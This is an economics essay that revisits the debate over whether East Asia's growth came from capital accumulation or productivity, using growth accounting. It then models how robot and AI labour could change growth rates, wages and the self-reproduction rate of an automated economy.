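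| Percentage points a year | Growth of output per worker | TFP, usual method | TFP with the capital it induces | Rise in capital–output ratio | Schooling and other workforce changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 4.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Singapore | 4.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| South Korea, without farming | 5.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Taiwan, without farming | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

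TFP's share of growth in output per worker rises from about half to almost four fifths in Hong Kong, from 42 to 60 per cent in Taiwan and from 32 to 48 per cent in South Korea. Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare themselves found that technical progress accounted for most of the growth in output per worker in these three economies. In Singapore the change makes TFP look slightly worse, because capital grew so much faster than output.

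Neither method shows why people invested. The usual method estimates how much growth would have remained if TFP had not grown and people had kept investing the same amounts, which is hard to imagine when returns were collapsing. The alternative assumes that productivity rises first and investment follows. That probably credits too much growth to TFP where new techniques arrived inside imported machines, or where a government forced people to save. For South Korea and Taiwan, the two methods give a plausible range for TFP's contribution. Under either method, TFP and capital each contributed a good deal to the growth of output per worker.

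The table covers output per worker, so it leaves out the growth that came from a larger share of people working. Rearranging the capital term does not make that growth count as productivity growth.

### Labour-saving progress that the accounts may miss

Suppose a mill has 100 weavers and 100 looms. Each weaver can tend only one loom, so another 100 of the same kind would stand idle. Then an engineer designs a loom that needs half as much attention, the mill replaces its old looms with 200 of the new ones, and output doubles. If capital's share of income is 0.4, growth accounting attributes 40 per cent of the increase to capital. But neither the extra looms nor the new design would have raised output alone.

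The mill is an extreme case of a low elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 1, a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use about 10 per cent more capital per worker. At 0.2, they use only about 2 per cent more. The production function in Young's accounts can have an elasticity other than 1, but he assumed that technical progress raised the productivity of capital and labour in equal proportion.

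Nelson and Pack (1999), in *The Asian Miracle and Modern Growth Theory*, doubted that assumption. Outside farming, South Korea's capital per worker rose about sevenfold between 1966 and 1990. With an elasticity below 1, this should have lowered the return on capital enough to reduce capital's share of income, but the share stayed fairly stable. Either the elasticity was close to 1, or labour-saving techniques kept up the demand for machines. If it was the techniques, capital's weight in the growth account was high only because of technical progress, and the account credits capital with some of the growth that progress produced.

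The difficulty is that both explanations fit the same figures. Rodrik (1997), in *TFPG Controversies, Institutions, and Economic Performance in East Asia*, calls this a fundamental indeterminacy and concludes that we cannot rule out very rapid labour-saving progress. Felipe and McCombie calculated how much it could matter, using the weights capital would have had over thirty years without any technical change:

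| TFP growth, per cent a year | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.6 | Elasticity of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Singapore | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| South Korea | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Taiwan | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

An elasticity of 0.2 would overturn Young's conclusion, while 0.6 would raise TFP growth by between half a percentage point and one percentage point. But the same correction also raises TFP growth in rich countries, and when Felipe and McCombie applied it to a group of them, East Asia's relative position did not change. Technical progress may therefore have been faster than Young thought, but this is not evidence that East Asia was exceptional.

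If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is not 1 and income shares are constant, capital and labour must each have grown as fast as output, after adjusting for changes in their effectiveness. In Young's 1994 figures for South Korea, output grew by 10.4 per cent a year and labour input by 6.4 per cent, so labour must have become about 4 per cent more effective each year. But capital grew by 13.7 per cent a year, so it must have become about 3.3 per cent less effective each year. Felipe and McCombie find that puzzling. Mechanisation may explain it, since a firm that replaces workers with machines gets more output from each worker and less from each machine.

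Nelson and Pack argue more broadly that buying machines was not enough. East Asian firms also grew larger, moved into new industries and worked hard at learning to use foreign technology. They think the same investment would have produced much less without that learning. This is plausible, but a growth account can't test it, because the machines appear in the figures whether or not the learning was difficult. If a firm pays full price for foreign technology, the technology may not show up as TFP at all, since an imported machine that costs twice as much because it is twice as good counts as twice as much capital.

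Rodrik instead asks why some countries in the region grew faster than others. Initial income, initial schooling and an index of institutional quality explain nearly all the differences, though three variables can easily fit so few countries. He doesn't reject accumulation as an explanation either, and NBER's *Capital and Institutions Stimulate Growth* quotes him as saying that the investment rate remains the best single predictor of growth. He also sees Hong Kong's flat investment share as a sign that moving from low to high investment takes an active government.

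Studies that drop Young's assumptions disagree about whether TFP was an important source of East Asian growth. Iwata, Khan and Murao (2003) estimated how output responds to each input without assuming competitive markets or a particular production function, and found that TFP had been an important source of growth between 1960 and 1995. Kim and Lau also rejected the assumption of competitive markets, along with constant returns to scale, but reached the opposite conclusion.

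### Is TFP only an accounting identity?

Felipe and McCombie's own objection goes further. The equation Y = wL + rK is true of any economy if r is defined as profits divided by capital, even one where monopolists set every price and the government sets every wage. The dual formula follows from it by algebra, so measured TFP growth always equals the weighted growth of wages and the profit rate. The figures therefore cannot show that TFP growth measures technology.

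Economists connect the two by assuming that a whole economy has a production function. Felipe and McCombie point out that thousands of firms can be added up in this way only under extremely strict conditions, such as every firm having the same production function with constant returns to scale, or relative prices never changing. Solow admitted in 1957 that talking seriously about an aggregate production function took more than the usual "willing suspension of disbelief".

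In a 1994 study of Singapore, Wong and Gang calculated TFP growth in 27 manufacturing industries from quantities and from prices. The two sets of figures matched almost perfectly, but they had to, because Wong and Gang had calculated the price of capital from the income left over after paying for everything else. The match was therefore not evidence that both measured true changes in productivity, as they had concluded. Hsieh's comparison avoids this problem because his prices came from other sources, but he still needs a production or cost function to interpret the result as technical progress.

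The residual is hard to interpret even if one accepts the method. Joseph Stiglitz, whom Felipe and McCombie quote, suggested that Hong Kong's higher TFP growth may have come from serving as mainland China's port while China's economy expanded. If so, that growth is weak evidence for the benefits of Hong Kong's free markets.

Felipe and McCombie also repeat Richard Nelson's comparison with a cake. It makes no sense to say that 30 per cent of a cake is due to the flour and 10 per cent to the baker's skill. But we can ask what a little more flour would do, which is closer to the question growth accounting is meant to answer. The objection is stronger over long periods. South Korea's capital outside farming grew more than twentyfold between 1966 and 1990, and nobody can say what that increase would have produced with the skills and techniques of 1966.

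The identity argument is a good reason not to treat TFP as a direct measure of technology, but it doesn't raise the estimates of TFP growth in East Asia. It applies to Hsieh's estimate of 1.8 per cent for Singapore as much as to Young's −0.3 per cent. It also doesn't affect Krugman's point about the limits of Singapore's workforce, which did not rely on growth accounting.

### Thirty years after the forecast

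Krugman expected the four economies to slow down but to keep growing faster than the West for at least another decade. Felipe and McCombie describe his forecast as stagnation, which is harsher than what he wrote. They also note that he said his argument had nothing to do with the causes of the 1997–98 financial crisis, although the crisis seemed to prove him right. Diminishing returns lower growth gradually, whereas South Korea's output fell by about 5 per cent in 1998 and grew by more than 10 per cent the year after.

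The slowdown came anyway:

| Output growth, per cent a year | Before | 1995–2004 | 2005–14 | 2015–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Singapore | 8.3 | 5½ | 6 | 3 |
| South Korea | 8.5 | 6 | 4 | 2½ |
| Taiwan | 8.7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| United States | | 3½ | 1½ | 2½ |

(The first column covers 1960–94, from Collins and Bosworth, except for Hong Kong, where it is Young's figure for 1966–91. The later averages come from national accounts and are rounded to the nearest half point.)

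Krugman was right that growth would slow in all four economies. He was wrong to expect Hong Kong to keep growing faster than the West, since it grew more slowly than the United States in the first decade after his article. Hong Kong had also relied least on investment and had the highest TFP growth of the four in his source, so the growth accounts were a poor guide to which economy would slow most. Its last decade also includes political unrest and the pandemic. The slowdown has not been steady, either. Taiwan's output grew by more than 7 per cent in 2025, when demand for its chips and servers soared, while South Korea's grew by about 1 per cent.

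Singapore kept growing partly by adding workers. Its government responded to the debate by setting a target of 2 per cent TFP growth a year, but the country's population also rose from about 3.4 million in 1994 to 6 million in 2024, largely through immigration. Lewis had described immigration as one way to escape a shortage of labour. Output grew by nearly 5 per cent a year over the thirty years, and output per person by about 3 per cent.

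Productivity must have kept growing in at least some of these economies, as South Korea shows. Its output per worker rose by nearly 3 per cent a year between 1994 and 2024. Shorter working hours roughly cancelled out better schooling, so any growth that did not come from TFP had to come from a rising ratio of capital to output. Young's figures for capital growth suggest that this ratio started at about 2. It could not have risen above about 4.4 in an economy that invested 35 per cent of its output, grew by 4 per cent a year and lost 4 per cent of its capital annually. With capital's share of income at one third, a rise from 2 to 4.4 would have added only 1.3 points a year to growth in output per worker. The remaining 1.5 points imply TFP growth of at least 1 per cent a year. That fits Collins and Bosworth's suggestion in 1996 that the region was starting to rely more on TFP and could sustain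 its growth. South Korea has slowed further more recently, with output per worker growing by only about 1.5 per cent a year between 2014 and 2024.

South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore have caught up with rich countries more than many readers of Krugman would have expected. On Collins and Bosworth's figures, income per person in 1990 was 45 per cent of the industrial countries' average in South Korea, 54 per cent in Taiwan and 79 per cent in Singapore. The United States was richer than that average, so they were even further behind it. By 2024, after adjusting for differences in prices, Singapore's output per person was far above the American level, Taiwan's and Hong Kong's were around nine tenths of it, and South Korea's was a little over 70 per cent. Singapore's figure overstates its residents' income because it includes the profits of foreign companies. Even so, diminishing returns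 did not keep these economies at middle incomes.

The accumulation claim therefore holds in a narrower form than Krugman gave it. East Asia's exceptional speed came mainly from increases in employment, schooling and investment that could not continue at the same pace, and growth slowed as they ended. There is a good case that TFP hardly grew in Singapore, but not in the other three economies. In Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan, TFP grew at least as fast as in many other successful economies, and some of their investment would not have been worth making without that growth.

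## Would robot labour work like surplus labour?

The four East Asian economies slowed partly because they could not keep raising the share of their people at work. Robots that did human jobs would remove that limit, because factories could build more of them. Capital could then produce labour, which Solow's 1956 model ruled out.

Schlogl and Sumner (2018), in *The Rise of the Robot Reserve Army*, adapt Lewis's model to automation. They divide an economy's jobs into those that are easy to automate, such as lifting and drilling, and those that are hard to automate, such as creative work done face to face. In the first group, automation creates "unlimited supplies of artificial labor". Each new robot has the same effect as one more person looking for work there, so wages fall and people move into the jobs that are hard to automate.

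Lewis's workers left farms for better pay, whereas robot labour pushes people out of farms and factories, mostly into services. Schlogl and Sumner expect low pay in services rather than mass unemployment. In their example, electronic payment at Indonesia's motorway toll booths threatened about 20,000 jobs. The state-owned operator promised to find the toll collectors other jobs, and by early 2018 nobody had reported mass lay-offs.

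Lewis rejected the argument, which he associated with Marx, that machines create surplus labour, because investment had until then reduced the reserve of workers. Schlogl and Sumner think current technology makes this rejection less safe, but their result depends on robots mainly replacing people. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a Latin American economy in which about half the workforce has informal jobs. In the model, cheaper AI creates formal jobs and raises wages if the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers is below one.

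Schlogl and Sumner also argue that the robot version of Lewis's model may have no turning point, because the supply of robots does not depend on population growth. They repeat this in their 2020 book, *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation*, and call the supply "genuinely unlimited". However, their framework has no robot factories and no price for a robot. Robot labour would be unlimited in Lewis's sense if owners could keep buying robots at a constant price. The economy's growth rate would then depend on that price.

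### Growth that does not fade

Take the production function from the earlier growth accounts and let robots do the same work as people:

Y = A K^α (L + R)^(1−α)

L is the number of human workers, which stays constant. R is robot labour, measured in human-worker equivalents, and each unit costs p to build. K is all other capital, such as buildings and tools. Total wealth is W = K + pR.

Owners invest in whatever earns more. An extra dollar of ordinary capital adds αY/K to yearly output. An extra dollar spent on robots buys 1/p of a worker and adds (1−α)Y/(p(L + R)). Owners adjust their investment until the two returns are equal, which happens when

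p(L + R)/K = (1−α)/α

Putting this back into the production function gives

Y = B(W + pL), where B = A α^α ((1−α)/p)^(1−α)

Once robots greatly outnumber people, pL hardly matters and Y = BW. Each dollar invested then adds B dollars to yearly output, however much the owners have already invested. If the economy invests a share s of its output and loses a share δ of its wealth each year to wear and tear, then

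growth rate = sB − δ

No term on the right-hand side falls as the economy grows, because owners add tools and workers in a fixed proportion, as Lewis's capitalists do until they run out of surplus labour.

Suppose each worker in a rich country has $250,000 of capital and produces $100,000 a year, of which $60,000 is wages. Capital then earns 16 per cent a year before wear and tear. The country invests 30 per cent of its output, loses 5 per cent of its capital each year and has no TFP growth. Without robots, output grows by 2.8 per cent a year at first, and growth fades to nothing as output per worker approaches $179,000. With robots that can do every job, the outcome depends on their price:

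| Cost of a robot that replaces one worker | Yearly output per dollar of wealth (B) | Long-run growth, per cent a year | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $0.23 | 2.0 | $46,700 |
| $100,000 | $0.35 | 5.6 | $35,400 |
| $50,000 | $0.54 | 11.1 | $26,800 |
| $25,000 | $0.81 | 19.4 | $20,300 |

Halving the price of a robot raises B by 52 per cent. Growth rises by more than 52 per cent, because wear and tear subtracts the same 5 percentage points at either price.

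Growth is faster during the transition. If robots suddenly become available at $100,000, the country has far more ordinary capital than it needs for its existing workforce. Owners put all their new investment into robots for about five years, and output grows by about 10 per cent a year. Growth then slows towards a steady 5.6 per cent.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use the same production function to work out when owners start building robots. In the example, they start when the price falls below $375,000, because a robot then earns more than the 16 per cent return on other capital. If the country had twice as much capital per worker, wages would be higher and robots would be worth building at any price below $750,000. Automation can therefore begin without robots becoming cheaper. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines can do all work at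 some finite cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

But robots can be worth building without being cheap enough to keep an economy growing. In the example, sB is smaller than δ at any price above about $350,000, so growth still slows to zero. Trammell and Korinek avoid this problem by assuming that TFP keeps rising. B is proportional to A, so steady TFP growth eventually lifts sB above δ, and after that the growth rate keeps increasing.

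### A ceiling on wages

Robots would limit wages much as subsistence earnings do in Lewis's model. No employer would pay a person more than it costs to have a robot do the same job. That cost consists of electricity and repairs, plus what the owner must earn on the purchase price:

highest wage = running cost + p × (net return on capital + wear and tear)

The example leaves out running costs, and the term in brackets equals B. At $100,000 a robot, the ceiling is therefore $35,400, about 40 per cent below the old wage. *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines* (Hoon, 2019) reaches the same conclusion with a model in which owners can instantly convert ordinary machines into robots. If robots in the model replace workers one for one, wages drop at once and never recover, although wealth and consumption keep growing.

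Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their original level once investors have equipped the larger workforce. With robots, wages may not recover, because investors can always build another robot instead of more equipment. If a robot costs $100,000, investors keep only about $67,000 of ordinary capital for each worker, human or robot, compared with $250,000 before robots.

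Cheaper robots lower the ceiling on human wages, but halving the price of a robot reduces the wage by only 24 per cent, because the return that owners can earn elsewhere goes up. Higher TFP also raises the return on all capital, which makes robots more expensive to hire and lets people ask for higher wages. In Lewis's cotton mill, by contrast, nearly all the gain from better techniques went to the owner. With α at 0.4 and TFP growing by 1 per cent a year, wages fall only if robot prices decline by more than 2.5 per cent a year.

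Rapid declines in robot prices bring the ceiling down in the long run, but they also hold it up for a while. If the price of new robots drops by 20 per cent a year, a $100,000 robot loses $20,000 of its value in the first year, and its owner must recover that loss too. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) includes this effect in its calculation.

Hanson points out that a machine's wage can fall below human subsistence, which is the floor for wages in Lewis's model. People who depended on selling their labour would then need another income. In the example with $100,000 robots, wages are 35 per cent of output when the economy produces $100,000 per person, and 3.5 per cent when it produces $1 million per person. Nearly all the rest goes to the owners of capital. Hanson notes that average human income could still rise quickly if people kept a constant fraction of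 the capital.

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages. He studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all useful work with computers. The computing power needed to replace a person limits that person's pay, but he expects average wages to be higher than before AGI. Unlike the example, his model takes the growth of computing power as given, so building computers doesn't divert investment from other equipment. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply in *Discussion* that the gain to workers is much less certain, citing evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

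### Workers found and workers built

In Lewis's model, families had already raised the workers, so employers could put all their investment into equipment. In the robot economy, robots eventually make up 60 per cent of wealth, so most investment goes into creating the workforce.

A robot requires more investment up front than a surplus worker, but its owner doesn't have to pay it wages every year. Workers spend most of their wages, whereas a robot's earnings go to its owner, who can reinvest them. In the earlier Lewis example, each worker in the capitalist sector earned 1.3 units a year and produced about 2.2 with 6.5 units of capital, and the sector grew by 13.3 per cent a year. If a robot does the same work and costs 3.9 units, or three years' wages, the owner has to invest 10.4 units, including the 6.5 units of capital the robot works with, but keeps all the output. If owners again reinvest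 everything they receive, the sector grows by 20.8 per cent a year.

If we ignore wear and tear, robots are cheaper to use than surplus workers and allow faster growth as long as a robot costs less than seven and a half years' wages. Where people earn $2,000 a year, that means less than $15,000. Low wages therefore give poor countries less reason to automate, although Schlogl and Sumner think more of the jobs there are technically easy to automate.

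Robot owners also take a risk that Lewis's employers avoid. A factory that loses its customers can dismiss its workers, who may be able to return to the family farm, but a robot's owner has already paid for it. In a slump, owners will hire out idle robots for anything above the running cost, and this competition could push human wages far below the usual ceiling.

Surplus labour runs out after a little over twenty years in the Lewis example. A stock of robots that grows by 11 per cent a year doubles every six or seven years, and the size of the population doesn't limit it. But robots need metals, electricity and somewhere to work. If these run short, robots cost more to build or run, the return on capital falls and the ceiling on human wages rises. A shortage of these inputs could therefore bring the robot economy to a turning point, as a shortage of workers does in the Lewis example.

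### How growth accounts would record a robot boom

Statisticians would probably count robots as capital, because they are equipment that somebody owns. Suppose robots cost $50,000, and both wealth and output grow by 11.1 per cent a year. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital, so capital has a weight close to 1 in growth accounting and accounts for almost all the growth. The human workforce is constant, so it adds nothing to growth, and TFP growth is close to zero.

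A growth accountant who kept capital's old weight of 0.4 would attribute only 4.4 percentage points of growth to capital, leaving TFP growth of 6.7 per cent a year, even though production methods had not improved.

With the right weights, growth accounting for the robot economy would look much like Young's for Singapore. But Krugman's reasons for expecting Singapore to slow down would not apply. The robot economy builds its extra workers and invests the same 30 per cent of output every year, so its growth does not depend on raising the share of people in work or the share of output invested, neither of which can rise forever.

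On Young's figures, Singapore's return on capital fell steeply, whereas B stays constant in the robot economy. An economist judging whether a robot boom could last should therefore look at the return on capital, because low TFP growth would not be a warning sign.

TFP growth would reappear if engineers learned to build robots with fewer inputs. National accounts might still record much of this gain as capital growth if statisticians counted the cheaper robots as more capital per dollar.

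### Earlier models of machine labour

Hanson also treats labour as the sum of human and machine work, but he assumes that doubling all the inputs raises output by only about 70 per cent. In his model, computer prices halve every two years, the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology improves by 1 per cent a year. The economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year while machines are too expensive to replace people, and by 45 per cent a year once they do replace them.

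Most of this acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If computer prices stayed constant, Hanson's formula would give growth of only about 4.3 per cent even after machines had taken over human work. His boom therefore depends much more on technical progress in making computers than the boom in the example does.

Hanson also considers a gradual transition in which machines first take the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. Suppose jobs are ranked from the smallest advantage to the largest, and the advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22 per cent a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years.

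Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use nearly the same model as the one above, with an exponent of 0.3 on capital. They set the cost of an AI worker at $15,000, based on the price of chips and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. With American figures and a saving rate of 20 per cent, output in the model grows by about 30 per cent a year. The pay of a worker whom AI can replace would fall from about $78,000 a year to about $23,000.

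The growth estimate is sensitive to several assumptions:

- Erdil and Besiroglu ignore wear and tear, but their cost estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years. If AI workers lose a third of their value each year and other capital loses 5 per cent, growth drops from 30 to about 5 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that doubling the saving rate to 40 per cent, which some East Asian countries have achieved, would make up for such losses.
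- The $15,000 covers computation but not a robot body. They cite a price of around $100,000 for an industrial welding robot. Adding that amount reduces growth to about 7 per cent, before any wear and tear.
- If the brain performs ten times as much computation as they assume, growth is about 6 per cent. Cheaper chips or more efficient software would work in the opposite direction.

Erdil and Besiroglu do not strongly endorse the calculation, and they expect robot prices to fall as production expands. The cost of a complete robot worker matters more than the choice between these models. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* instead uses records of what each industry buys from the others, and estimates that physical output could double about every year.

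### Is the conclusion built into the assumption?

A sceptic could say that all this follows directly from writing labour as L + R, which assumes that a robot can do everything a worker can. If it can, owners can expand every input in the production function, and growth does not fade. The algebra shows how such robots would affect an economy, but it is not evidence that anyone can build them.

Restrepo tries to derive the sum from a more basic assumption. In his model, each kind of work takes a finite amount of computing power, and total computing power keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output can't rise indefinitely unless people or computers do more of it. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, their limited number would eventually hold back the economy, so it would become worthwhile to use computers for that work too. Once computers do some of every kind of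 bottleneck work, a person's contribution is worth the computing power it saves. Output then depends on the sum of human and computer work, even if the two were complements before.

This explains how an economy could reach perfect substitution without starting there. But it assumes that every task has a finite computing cost, which is nearly as strong as assuming perfect substitution from the start. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) instead assumes that computers can never do some physical work, at any cost. Labour then permanently keeps a positive share of income.

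Growth can continue without end even if capital is not a perfect substitute for labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, for example, enough investment can sustain growth, as in Solow's example of machines that produce something without workers. Thompson and colleagues similarly argue that output could keep growing if AI did enough kinds of work, even if sport were left to people because nobody wanted to watch machines play it.

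The prediction of a wage ceiling is less robust than the prediction of fast growth. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise as capital accumulates. With an elasticity of substitution of 2 and a constant human workforce, wages grow half as fast as output. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also finds that labour income can survive when machines do almost every task, if the remaining human work becomes productive enough.

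Machines might not have to replace people throughout the economy to sustain growth. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines alone build capital goods, but consumer goods still require both machines and people. If capital has an exponent of 0.4 in consumer goods production and the stock of machines grows by 10 per cent a year, consumption grows by 4 per cent a year indefinitely. This requires an elasticity of substitution between machines and people of exactly 1 in making consumer goods. If it were lower, consumption could grow only as fast as human workers became more productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* likewise predicts that such "weak links" will slow any acceleration.

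Perfect substitution of robots for workers is not enough by itself to sustain growth. Thompson and colleagues question whether doubling only an economy's labour and computing power would double its output, since production may also need materials that no amount of work can produce. In Hanson's model, machines replace people perfectly, but output less than doubles when the inputs double, so growth would eventually fade if computers stopped getting cheaper and general technology stopped improving.

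## How fast could an economy grow if it built its own workers?

The earlier model of a robot economy used invented figures. Researchers have since tried to use data from real factories instead, and several estimates suggest that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. This growth would compound because each new machine would help build the next. AI could also bring one-time gains in output, like those Singapore made as a larger share of its people took jobs, and these would probably come first.

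### Gains that happen only once

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, starts with a period when AI can do office work but robots cannot yet do most manual work. People would still do the physical jobs, under AI direction. They might wear phones with cameras and microphones, for example, so that AI could follow their work and advise them as they went along. The note estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

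- Workers become about twice as productive, as AI brings the average worker close to the level of the best.
- Firms become about three times as productive, which is roughly the gap between an average firm and a top one.
- The number of manual workers doubles, as people move from offices to factories and building sites.

The former office workers would be surplus labour much as Lewis understood it. AI would be doing their old jobs, so office output would not fall when they left.

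Tenfold is probably too high. Top firms tend to have better workers and newer equipment, so the first two gains overlap. The estimate also leaves out the machines that the extra labour would need. Suppose better management triples TFP, and more and better workers quadruple the labour input. If equipment stays the same and capital has a weight of 0.4, output rises about sevenfold, whereas multiplying the three gains gives a twelvefold rise. Even a sevenfold rise would require far more steel and electricity than existing plants could supply.

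If output did rise tenfold over ten years, the economy would grow by 26 per cent a year. Then this source of growth would end, because the offices would have no more people to send and workers would be about as productive as they could get.

Running existing plants and machines day and night would bring another gain of this kind. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) puts the working week at 40 hours in American construction and 46 in mining, out of a possible 168. A digger that works 40 hours could work at most 4.2 times as long. Power stations and other utilities already run for the equivalent of 140 hours a week, so they could add only a fifth.

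### How fast can machines reproduce?

Growth can compound once robots do all the work of making machines and more robots. The economy's maximum growth rate is then its self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which its capital can expand if it reinvests all its output. Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates this rate from data on what each industry buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it holds.

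An imaginary economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. It has 300 identical machines, and labour is free. A machine in a steelworks makes 4 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a workshop builds one new machine a year, using 2 tonnes of steel. One machine in ten wears out each year.

The economy grows fastest with 200 machines in workshops and 100 in steelworks. The steelworks make 400 tonnes, exactly enough for the workshops to build 200 machines. Thirty machines wear out, so the stock grows by 170, or 57 per cent. With 150 machines in each industry, half the steel would be left over and growth would be 40 per cent. With 250 in the workshops, steel would run short and growth would drop to 23 per cent.

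For any number of industries, the balance is

x = Mx + Dx + gCx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Mx is the materials they use up, and Dx is what they need to replace worn-out capital. C records how much capital each industry holds per unit of output, so gCx is the new capital required for growth at rate g. Nothing goes to consumers. If the two-industry economy makes s tonnes of steel and m machines a year, the equations are

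s = 2m

m = (0.1 + g)(s/4 + m)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives 1 = 1.5(0.1 + g), so g is 0.57. When there are hundreds of industries, a computer finds the highest growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

These rates assume that new machines start work as soon as they are built, so growth compounds continuously. At a rate of 0.57 a year, output grows by 76 per cent in a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate, which here is 1.2 years.

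Now suppose each machine needs a robot operator, which takes a tenth as much steel and machine time to build as the machine. The growth rate drops from 0.57 to 0.51. If the robots took no steel or machine time to build, the rate would return to 0.57 but go no higher, because the economy would still need machines to make machines.

### What the American data give

Binder applies this method to the 2017 American tables, which he divides into 398 industries. He adds roads, water systems and public power companies to private firms' capital, which raises the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, the economy could grow at 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years.

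He then adds the cost of replacing workers. A $30,000 robot working around the clock does the physical work of about four people. A data-centre server that costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, does the mental work of 130. Including these costs lowers the growth rate only to 0.56, so output doubles in 1.2 years. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, the rate would be 0.33 and output would double in 2.1 years.

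Labour costs matter so little because robots and computing are a small part of what the economy has to build. In the fastest-growing mix, robot factories and data centres produce about 2 per cent of output, compared with 20 per cent for construction and 17 per cent for machinery. Once labour is nearly free, capital determines how fast the economy grows, as it does in Lewis's model while surplus labour lasts.

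Binder's economy grows much faster than most of the earlier robot examples, mainly because it reinvests everything. With robots at $50,000, the earlier economy grew by 11 per cent a year when it invested 30 per cent of its output. If it invested all its output, it would grow by 49 per cent a year.

Other rich countries give similar results. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 of them with coarser tables, and set aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because of data problems. The rest ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The United States came out at 0.54 with these tables, below the 0.61 from the detailed ones.

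### Longer hours, delays and consumption

The following table shows how other assumptions change the American estimate. Each row keeps the costs from the rows above it.

| Growth rate per year | Present hours | Day and night, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
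| With construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Longer operating hours raise output per machine only once, but they raise the growth rate permanently, because a machine that does more work each year also produces new machines sooner. Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. Robots could maintain equipment faster than people do, but furnaces would still have to cool and cutting tools would wear out.

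Delays are more harmful in a fast-growing economy, because the materials tied up in an unfinished factory could have been producing more machines. In the two-industry example, a six-month wait before each new machine starts work reduces growth from 0.57 to 0.44, and a two-year wait reduces it to 0.28.

The table assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders add materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, and a six-month wait implies a building that takes a year. Most factories now take one to two years, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. One year is therefore at the fast end of normal practice, but does not require record speeds.

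Consumption makes the biggest difference. Binder uses a standard formula for how much a society would choose to save:

growth rate = (maximum rate − ρ) / θ

ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. The last row of the table fits a ρ of about 0.10 and a θ of about 1.5. At present hours, for example, (0.45 − 0.10)/1.5 gives 0.23. The economy then reinvests about half of what remains after replacing worn-out capital.

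Davidson remarked in an online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* that his and Hadshar's estimates implicitly assume all output is reinvested. By comparison, Singapore's investment peaked at 47 per cent of output, and part of that only replaced old equipment. Davidson thought each doubling would take five times as long if people went on consuming 80 per cent of output, as they do now.

Wear and tear can make the slowdown worse. Suppose the two-industry economy keeps one new machine in five and sells the rest to consumers. It adds 40 machines a year and loses 30 to wear, so it grows by about 3 per cent a year and needs 21 years to double. A real economy might do better, because many of the things people consume take less capital to produce than machines do. But fast growth requires a large rise in saving as well as capable robots.

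Binder argues that competition would bring this about. If two countries start out equal and can grow at a rate of up to 0.8 a year, and one reinvests all its output while the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. In a later article for AI Frontiers, he calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, as would the supply of goods and services to its people.

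One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would want all this output, since nobody buys a car every other day. Another replied that governments could put any amount of it into an arms race. So a lack of consumer demand need not stop growth, but the growth rate would depend partly on politics, which can't be predicted from production data.

### Why the first doubling takes longest

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only if it has the right mix of industries, and no economy today has it. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output, compared with 17.1 per cent in the fastest-growing mix. Primary metals would have to rise from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent.

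In a simple example, an ordinary economy produces 100 units a year and invests 10 of them in a new robot economy, which starts from nothing and reinvests all its own output. As in the two-industry example, the robot economy's capital is worth one and a half years' output and can grow at a rate of 0.57 a year. After four years, the robot economy also produces 100 units a year, so total output has doubled. The next doubling takes 1.8 years, and the one after that takes 1.5.

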